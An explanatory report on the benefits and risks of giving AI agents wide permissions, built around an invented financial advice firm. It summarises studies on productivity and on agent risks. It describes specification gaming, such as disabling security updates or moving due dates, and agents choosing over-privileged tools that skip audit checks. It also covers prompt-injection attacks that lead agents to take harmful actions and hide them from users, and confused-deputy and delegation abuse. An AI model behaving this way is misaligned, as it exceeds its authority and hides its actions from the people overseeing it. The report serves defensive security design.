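# Delegating authority to AI agents in sensitive environments: the efficiency gains and the risks of wide privileges

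## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. For example, an agent connected to a payment system can pay a refund, while a chatbot can only explain how to get one. Organisations use agents to manage calendars, answer customers, write and release software, and sift security alerts. Much of this work takes place in sensitive environments, where an agent can reach confidential information, such as client records and staff email, or systems whose failure causes serious harm, such as bank payments and the servers behind a live product.

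Giving an AI agent authority in a sensitive environment means granting it rights in particular computer systems and deciding how much it may do with them before a person checks. Each extra right can save labour, but it also adds to what an error, an attacker or an odd choice by the agent can damage. Most of the vocabulary for this trade-off comes from computer security and is decades older than language models.

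### From a request to a call on another system

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that repeatedly calls tools in a loop. In its example, a user wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary as a text file. The model requests a search of the mailbox, and the software around it runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests the full messages, writes the summary and requests a write to the disk. A developer fixes the steps of an ordinary program in advance, but the model generates an agent's steps while the task is running. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that prompts that look identical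 can lead to different actions.

The loop has four parts. The model interprets the situation and picks the next step. Tools are the functions it can call, such as a mailbox search or a payment instruction. Data is whatever the agent reads, including emails, files, database records and web pages. Memory holds material from earlier steps or earlier tasks. The output of the tools and memory goes into the same text as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them.

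The example from here on is an invented financial advice firm with 20,000 clients and an AI agent that handles 500 service requests each working day. When a client emails to say she has moved house, the software around the model gives it the email, the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool ("find client record") and fills in the inputs (her name and client number). The software turns this text into a request to the client database and attaches a secret that identifies the sender. The database checks the secret and whether this sender may open this record, then returns either the record or a refusal. The software passes the result back to the model, which may then ask to change the address through the same process. The model picks each action, but the action happens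 only if the database accepts the secret and the sender has permission.

Many agents make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to tools and data. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) judged it the most widely adopted protocol of its kind. MCP's first design had no authentication, and developers added it after users complained. When South wrote, there was still a gap in how MCP servers connect to other systems. An MCP server often stands between the agent and the system that holds the data, and it has to sign in to that system separately, frequently through a custom arrangement. A firm can therefore carefully control what the agent may ask of the server and still leave the server with credentials that give access to far more.

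### Permissions, credentials and scope

A permission, or privilege, is a right to read, change, send, delete or start something in a particular system. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained why permissions are needed using the example of two airline clerks who share a database. The reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. The boarding clerk can also print the whole passenger list for the flights in his charge. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservations desk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The advice firm will also have to choose whether its agent can look up only people it can already name or see everyone.

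A request to a system normally carries a credential, which is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves who is asking. Checking the credential is authentication. Deciding whether that party may do what it asks is authorisation. The proof is often weak. Fisher and Galluzzo point out in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that anyone who gets hold of a fixed API key (a long password for software) can call the service with it, and that the key typically gives access to everything the service offers. A token is a credential that an authorisation server issues, usually under a standard called OAuth, and it can state which actions it covers and when it expires. But the common kind, the bearer token, works for anyone who presents it. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration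 files and logs, where an agent or anyone else can find them.

Scope is the set of actions and data that a credential or a task covers. The two scopes often differ. The task "update this client's address" covers one field in one record, but the credential that the agent uses for it may cover every field in 20,000 records. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see all meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

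Credentials also differ in how long they last. Standing access means permissions that stay active whether or not a task is under way. If the advice firm's agent works office hours on a key that never expires, the agent or a thief can also use that key at three on Sunday morning. The agencies' guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related argument in 1975, that every access should be checked for authority and that designers should be sceptical of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

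### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from accidents and errors, though it does not prevent them. When somebody misuses a privilege, investigators also need to examine only the few programs that held it. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat this rule, or the seven others they offered with it, as absolute, but they thought a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

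For an ordinary program, someone can work out the minimum permissions in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues show why this fails for an agent. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, that the job is done. The least privilege for that task is the right to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Then the user asks the same agent to summarise the issue. Now it needs to read, and it no longer needs to write. The right permissions can't be determined until the user gives the agent a task, and they change with the next request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST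 draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it is deployed. This difficulty makes it tempting to grant in advance everything the agent might need.

An agent's or credential's blast radius is everything that could be exposed or damaged if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. It depends on the credential's scope, not on how much work the agent normally does. At one request per client, the advice firm's agent accesses 500 records on a working day, or 2.5% of the client list. If its credential opens all 20,000 records, the blast radius includes all of them from the first minute.

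### Reading, changing and acting without a person

An AI agent's authority covers what it can read, what it can change, and how far it acts without a person. These are separate matters, though people often speak of an agent's "access" or "autonomy" as if each were a single thing.

The distinction between reading and changing information is old. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the denial of its use to people entitled to it. An agent that can only read can contribute to the release of information. An agent needs a right to change or delete in order to alter a record, and one that can shut down a server can deny its use to everyone. Sending counts as changing, because an email that leaves the firm alters something outside it, and the message can include whatever the agent has read. MCP draws a similar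 line between resources, which are read-only data that the application supplies to the model, and tools, which are functions that the model chooses to call. But some tools, such as a mailbox search, only read, so a firm that wants to know what its agent can alter has to look at what each tool does.

An agent's independence from people is separate from its permissions. Booth and colleagues describe independence as a range that runs from human approval of actions to autonomous action in response to an input. For example, two agents can hold the same right to start payments, but one prepares each payment and then stops at an approval gate, a point at which an agent must wait until a person allows the next action, while the other pays without waiting. Their credentials look identical to the bank, and a list of permissions would not show the difference. An agent may also run all night unsupervised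 with permission only to read a public price list.

### Borrowed accounts and separate identities

An agent has to sign in under some identity, and the quick way is to let it use an employee's. Fisher and Galluzzo write that giving agents personal or company logins has quickly become common. They base this on public comments on the NIST draft and conversations with people in the industry, and they give no count. Similarly, an agent can run on an employee's own computer under her user account, which many software developers find convenient.

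Suppose the advice firm wants its agent to update addresses and lets it use the login of Dana, a senior adviser who can approve withdrawals. The agent can now approve withdrawals as well, because the login carries all of Dana's permissions and the systems it signs in to cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. South notes that logs, too, often show a call by an agent exactly as they would show an action by the user. If a client's address turns out to be wrong, the log shows that Dana changed it at 10:14, and Dana may have no idea what happened. This matters for a financial firm because NIST singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that need non-repudiation, which means that whoever carried out a transaction cannot credibly deny it later.

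An agent can instead have its own identity, with its own identifier, credentials and permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. "Principal" is Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the party that receives permissions, which is why they called it "the unit of accountability". When the agent works on behalf of a particular person, South wants delegation instead of impersonation, with a token that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. The log entry then shows that the service agent changed the address at 10:14 on Dana's authority. If the agent misbehaves, the firm can cancel its credentials without interrupting Dana's work.

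Giving an agent its own account lets a firm grant it fewer permissions than any employee has, which the firm cannot do while the agent is signed in as an employee. But the firm has to set those limits itself. If it gives the account broad permissions instead, the agencies' guidance describes how an attacker might work through the trusted agent and leave audit entries that look legitimate. An agent in that position is a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf.

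The standards for this are only partly ready. South finds that existing ones work well when an agent serves one user inside one organisation. When South wrote, they were weaker for agents that cross between organisations or serve several people at once, and no popular protocol supported an agent shared by a team. The advice firm's agent would probably be shared in this way, since it works through a queue that belongs to the whole service desk, and it isn't obvious on whose authority it would act. There is interest in the problem, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the NIST draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

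### The advice firm's five permissions

Assume, then, that the invented firm gives its agent its own identity and has to decide what to put in it. Five permissions are on the table, in rising order:

1. **Read the record behind the open request.** The agent can open one client's file, and only while that client's request is open.
2. **Read all records.** It can open any of the 20,000 files at any time.
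3. **Change non-financial fields.** It can edit entries such as a postal address or a telephone number.
4. **Send email outside the firm.** It can write to clients, and to anyone else with an address.
5. **Start payments.** It can instruct a transfer of money.

The order concerns only access, not supervision. The firm could let the agent start payments but have a person approve each one, or let it read all 20,000 files without supervision.

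## What do organisations gain from giving agents more access?

The advice firm could start with a tool that is not allowed to change, send or pay anything. The tool reads a client's message and drafts an answer, and an employee corrects the draft, sends it and updates the record. Tools like this already save time, so the case for wider permissions depends on what an agent adds once it can act.

### Tools that only suggest

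*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business-software company while it introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant followed each customer's chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and those with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as those without it who had been there for more than six. The most skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. This is an early result from a single firm, with a model now several generations old. The firm also didn't choose at random which workers got the tool first, so they may have differed from the rest.

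*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a stronger design because the researchers assigned access at random. The subjects were support workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba who handled returns, refunds and delivery problems on its shopping site, Taobao. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. The tool helped workers identify problems sooner and finish chats faster, and customers gave them better ratings. But it had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

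Among the fifth of Alibaba workers with the highest earlier ratings, customer ratings fell with the assistant and more customers came back for more help. These workers handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that those who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat. They attribute this to the assistant disrupting routines that had worked well, rather than to blind trust in it, since the top workers used its suggestions less than others did.

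Neither assistant needed much access. A tool like this has to read the conversation and perhaps the order or account behind it, which is close to the first of the advice firm's five permissions. A firm can therefore get a gain of this size without letting software act on anything. But its output is still limited by how fast its staff can work, because a person has to read every draft and carry out every step.

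### Agents that do the work

The most detailed measurements of agents that take actions come from software development. A coding agent can open and edit files and run tests. Its work often ends in a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can inspect before someone merges it into the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

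That figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. He and colleagues' main estimate is 1.46 times. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. This estimate is also uncertain, as two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and doubled only after about nine months.

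Conditions at the company were also close to ideal, because it put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools and much of its code was new. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, and note that an earlier trial found experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. They checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. They can't tell from their data how much the extra code was worth to the company.

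Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tried to trace the gains through to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. They distinguished three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files while the developer watches and approves the changes. An autonomous agent works on a task alone and returns a pull request.

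Adopting all three tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. The table gives each tool's separate effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of the developer's previous output. The last row counts only work the agents themselves submitted.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
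| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agent | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agent | +658% | +34% | +72% | not estimated |

People may adopt a new tool just when they are about to work harder, which would make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. They found no lasting effect for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, and a 23% effect for Docker, a tool for packaging software. The agents' effects on commits are larger than 23%, so the timing of adoption probably doesn't fully explain them.

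The extra software has not found many users so far. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of newly launched apps in their first three months did not rise on any app store for which Demirer and colleagues had usage data. They could not observe software that companies write for internal use, which may have found more users.

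### How much of the gain depends on access?

The table does not establish that more autonomy brings more output, because none of these studies gave the same agent different permissions in different teams and compared the results. Demirer and colleagues come closest, but their three kinds of tool differ in more than access. The agents arrived later and run on better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, they found that the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, although the type of tool had stayed the same. The users differ too. The long-run gain in commits was 199% for people who adopted Claude Code and 43% for people who adopted GitHub's own supervised agent, and some of that gap may come from differences between the people who chose each product.

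One result in the table does point to a specific permission. Autonomous agents increased pull requests more (72%) than commits (34%), whereas the other tools had a smaller effect on pull requests than on commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to autonomous agents' ability to create pull requests themselves. An agent saves a person a step when it is allowed to take that step, and the advice firm could expect a similar gain if its agent could fill in a new address instead of only suggesting it.

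The table has no figure for autonomous agents' effect on releases because Demirer and colleagues did not estimate one, as the agents can't release software. The gains in the last row therefore come from agents that could prepare a change but not release it to users. Version control, the system that stores the code, also keeps each commit reversible. Mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo in these conditions. The results therefore support letting agents prepare work for a person to approve, but they are weak evidence for letting agents email clients or start payments, which take effect outside the firm at once.

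Broad permissions also save administrative work, though none of these studies measured the saving. An agent's needs change with every request, so a firm that grants broad permissions at the start avoids working out permissions for each task and avoids tasks stalling because a system refuses access. For the advice firm, this would be the main attraction of letting the agent read all 20,000 records instead of one at a time. However, the firm could get much of the same saving by automating the grant of narrow permissions.

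### Earnings across whole firms

If agents save as much as the coding figures suggest, some of the savings should eventually appear in company accounts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

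The two figures are not perfectly comparable. The earnings figure covers firms of every size and every kind of AI, including chatbots. It also records only whether there was an effect, so a company whose gain doubled would look the same as in 2025. The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant would reflect some of that growth, but it was also flat, at about 6%. All of these figures are self-reported. They don't support the idea that scaling agents quickly raises profits, but they don't show that agents are unprofitable either, since the benefits may take more than a year to appear.

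Individuals were more positive, with 80% saying AI had improved their own productivity. Respondents also reported savings, most often in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. These are managers' estimates, and they don't separate agents that act from tools that advise. Running costs offset part of the benefit, and about one respondent in five said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

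### Why the gains shrink along the way

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model of software production as a chain of stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort at the stage itself, such as reviewing and fitting the pieces together. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their autocomplete data, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

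(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 0.75 reflects how strongly a stage depends on incoming material, and the 0.25 how strongly it depends on people. The power of −3 follows from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value below 1 means that code and human effort work mainly as complements, so extra code is a poor substitute for effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts that the number of files a developer works on will grow by a factor of 1.54, and the measured figure was 1.51. As A becomes very large, the first term approaches zero and the whole expression approaches 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if the people there worked no more than before.

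Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and agents do better than it predicts at some stages because they also do part of the later work. But the company that He and colleagues studied shows the same mechanism. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merging.

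Human reviewers coped by reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after AI review, with no person involved.

He et al. found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, these measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years, which are among the problems that human review is meant to catch.

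Other data suggest that thin review is common, though AI may not always be the cause. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those made with AI. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

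Besides reviewing agents' work, people still have to handle the cases that never suit automation. On Taobao, a chatbot takes each customer first, and support workers get the problems it can't resolve. As agents handle more of the simple requests, the ones left for staff are likely to be harder on average, so a firm that budgets for them at the old average will budget too little. The remaining staff also have to know the work. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports from its own usage data that success with the tool depends on how well a person understands the problem, not on whether they trained as a programmer.

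Rework may use up more of the time saved, but the evidence for this is weaker. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported bugs, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing new bugs that AI had introduced or old ones they had previously left.

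### The case for removing the checks

A manager could reasonably conclude from these results that human work is what limits the gains, and Demirer and colleagues' model gives a formal version of that argument. In the model, a tool used near the end of the chain adds more to final output than an equally powerful tool at the start, because fewer human stages come after it. The gains are capped unless AI also takes over the later stages completely, so that nobody has to review its work. On this reasoning, a firm that already has a fast agent gets the most from its next permission by letting the agent complete the step where work is piling up.

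Managers receive similar advice. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school about the Demirer study, recommends looking for places where AI can ease human work, including "reducing the red tape associated with approvals". Some approvals are red tape, but the model behind the advice counts only the developer's time and the cost of running the AI. Because it omits the damage that a bad release does, it can be used to estimate the time and money a check takes but not the damage the check prevents.

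The advice firm has a strong incentive to give an agent more access. Suppose a service request takes an employee six minutes on average, so the 500 daily requests take 50 hours of staff time. A drafting tool with the 15% productivity gain from the customer-support study would save about six and a half hours. Suppose instead that an agent can find the record, prepare the change and write the reply for 450 of the requests, and an employee spends one minute checking each. The checks take seven and a half hours. The other 50 requests are awkward and take employees ten minutes each, or a little over eight hours in total. If nine mistakes a day get past the check and each takes half an hour to correct, the corrections take another four and a half hours. The total is about 20 hours, a saving of nearly 30.

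These inputs are invented, but the pattern would hold even if they changed considerably. The agent saves far more time than the drafting tool because it carries out steps itself. Checking then accounts for over a third of the remaining time, so it is the obvious place to look for further savings. Dropping the check frees seven and a half hours a day. If each mistake takes up half an hour, the firm saves time overall unless at least 15 additional mistakes a day get through.

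McKinsey's survey offers a commercial reason for caution, because the companies that reported the largest returns from AI don't seem to have achieved them by abandoning human checks. The 6% of respondents in this group were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. However, there were only 92 such respondents, and successful companies may simply be better run in general.

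The advice firm's calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that a mistake takes half an hour to correct. That is plausible for a mistyped telephone number that someone notices. But if employees cost $30 an hour, removing the check saves $225 a day, and a single unrecoverable wrong payment of $20,000 would cancel about 89 working days of those savings.

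## Why does the possible harm grow with an agent's access?

An agent can wrongly send a $20,000 payment only if it has permission to start payments. A tool that only drafts replies may misread a request just as badly, but an employee has to act on the draft before any money leaves the firm. Permissions therefore limit the harm a failure can do, whether the agent made a mistake or somebody attacked it. Some extra permissions also make failure more likely, because they give the agent more ways to go wrong and attackers more reason to target it.

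### Mistakes and shortcuts

Suppose two clients of the advice firm share a surname, and the agent enters one client's new address in the other's file. If the agent could open only the record for the current request, the database would prevent this mistake. If it can edit any record, the mistake could send one client's pension statement to the other's house. If the agent has misread its standing instructions rather than a single email, it could repeat the error on every request until somebody notices. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that a single failure of an over-privileged agent could quickly become a serious incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

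People may take a while to notice an agent's mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that language models often fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible answers, often with no clear sign of this in the output.

An agent can also achieve its goal in a way nobody wanted, which is known as specification gaming. In the Directorate's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. At the advice firm, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue requests could move the due dates. That would be a scope violation, an action outside what the operator intended, even though the agent's permissions allowed it. Both shortcuts depend on a permission, one to change update settings and the other to edit due dates. Each further permission to change something adds shortcuts that the firm has to foresee and forbid.

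### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Permissions that an agent doesn't need would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gave an agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were standard, and the other three had wider powers or bypassed safeguards. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's line manager. A standard tool edits that field through the personnel system, with the usual notifications and audit log. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once.

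The first time the agent called the standard tools, they returned a temporary error, such as a message that the service was down for maintenance. The agent had up to five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every standard tool. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

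Errors from ordinary tools account for much of this over-privileged tool use. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models and also tested the three smallest without errors. Two small Qwen models had over-privileged rates of 56.6% and 63.4% with errors, but used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios without them. The headline figures therefore apply when every ordinary tool fails at the first attempt, and would overstate the problem under normal conditions.

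The measure is also lenient, because it stops counting the use of a powerful tool as premature once the agent has tried each standard tool once, even though a second try would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues found that the model Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87%. Their results for individual models also differ from the originals, most of all for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 12.9% rather than the original 55.9%. The five larger models ranked in the same order in both studies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

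Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in both studies, but in the rerun it completed only about 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A firm that judges agents by how many requests they finish would prefer a model that escalates, and might not notice why it finishes more.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably fix this either. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both became far more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because changing an employee's manager is a legitimate request, so there is nothing to refuse.

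### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In prompt injection, an outsider can use the agent's permissions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered on a web page runs as a command in the database behind it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text separately as data, which the database never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

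He says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that standard, the advice firm should ask, for each permission, whether it could accept giving that permission to anyone whose email the agent reads.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary for the user.

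Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. However, a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when each attempt takes only an email. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 emails would give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a burst of strange emails might alert the firm, but in the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

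Later tests don't show that the problem has been solved. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, found that on average 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent. This doesn't mean agents have become more vulnerable, because the two tests used different attacks and the competition counted every failed try. The competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes these rounds as covering irreversible harms such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

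### Reading, sending and paying in combination

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together make data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to text an outsider may have written, and a way to send data out. An outsider has no way to mislead an agent that never reads outside text, an agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and if the agent can't send data out, the data stays inside the firm. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers found this kind of weakness. Vendors usually fixed it by blocking the agent's way to send data out, which suggests that removing one of the three abilities can be enough to prevent theft.

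The advice firm's agent reads clients' emails, so it already handles text from outsiders. If it can also open the record behind the current request and send email outside the firm, a malicious email could expose that record. If the firm lets the agent read all records, the same email could expose up to 20,000. This exposure requires both reading and sending permissions, so a manager who approves "read all records" in March and "send email" in June may never consider what they allow together. Other tools can also send data out. For example, a tool that can load an image from a web address can pass data to whoever runs that address.

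Willison's test covers data theft, so an agent that passes it can still be dangerous. An outsider can trick an agent into making a fraudulent payment if the agent reads outside text and has the right to pay. Similarly, an outsider who gets an agent to change a client's address may be able to redirect her post without ever seeing her file.

### A trusted program working for the wrong person

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

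The person who misuses an agent's access may be an insider who makes the request openly. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent uses its own administrative rights to answer. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. Because the agent has broad write access, it does both and may destroy evidence.

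The danger comes from the gap between the agent's rights and those of the person asking. There is no point in tricking an agent that can do only what the requester could do alone. At the advice firm, a trainee who may see only 50 records could gain by tricking an agent that can read all of them. If an agent can start payments, almost everyone on the staff could gain by tricking it, and so could any outsider who can get it to read an email.

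*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why agents worsen the old problem of programs that hold rights their requesters lack. A hostile request can arrive inside a document instead of as an explicit command, and the authority behind an action may be spread across several people, agents and services. Agents also decide probabilistically, so an agent may refuse a request in testing and accept it a week later. Testing the model can therefore reduce the risk but cannot establish that it is safe to give it such rights.

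### Stolen credentials and borrowed authority

A thief who has the agent's credential can bypass the model and send requests directly to the database, so the model's training and instructions offer no protection. He can reach everything the credential gives access to for as long as it stays valid. The Australian Signals Directorate says theft becomes possible when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. It adds that monitoring tools may miss the thief because they look for unusual behaviour and he is acting under a trusted identity.

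Agents can also pass work to other agents, and authority often goes with it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the resulting failures to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a hidden request for a payment. The coordinator passes this request to a finance agent, but not the read-only limit on the original task. The payment system receives a valid credential and cannot tell that the user never asked for a payment.

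Models generally don't learn to question the authority behind a prompt, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls an agent with few privileges may forge a message that a more powerful agent accepts. An agent with narrow permissions can therefore still do great harm if a more powerful one acts on what it writes. Shutting down a coordinating agent may not end the problem, because the agents it started can keep running.

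### The procurement agent

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance that six security agencies published in May 2026, combines several of these routes in an invented scenario. An organisation uses an agent to manage purchasing approvals and messages to suppliers. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments.

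| Step in the scenario | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| The attacker reaches the agent through a low-risk tool | The tool's connection to an agent with far greater rights |
| The attacker changes contracts | The agent's right to edit the contract store |
| The attacker approves payments | The agent's right to approve payments in the financial systems |
| The broad access is still there when the attack comes | Standing access, which the organisation reviewed only at launch |
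| Other agents accept the procurement agent's actions | Their habit of relying on its output without checking it |
| No alert goes off, and detection comes late | The agent's trusted identity, which makes the log entries look legitimate |

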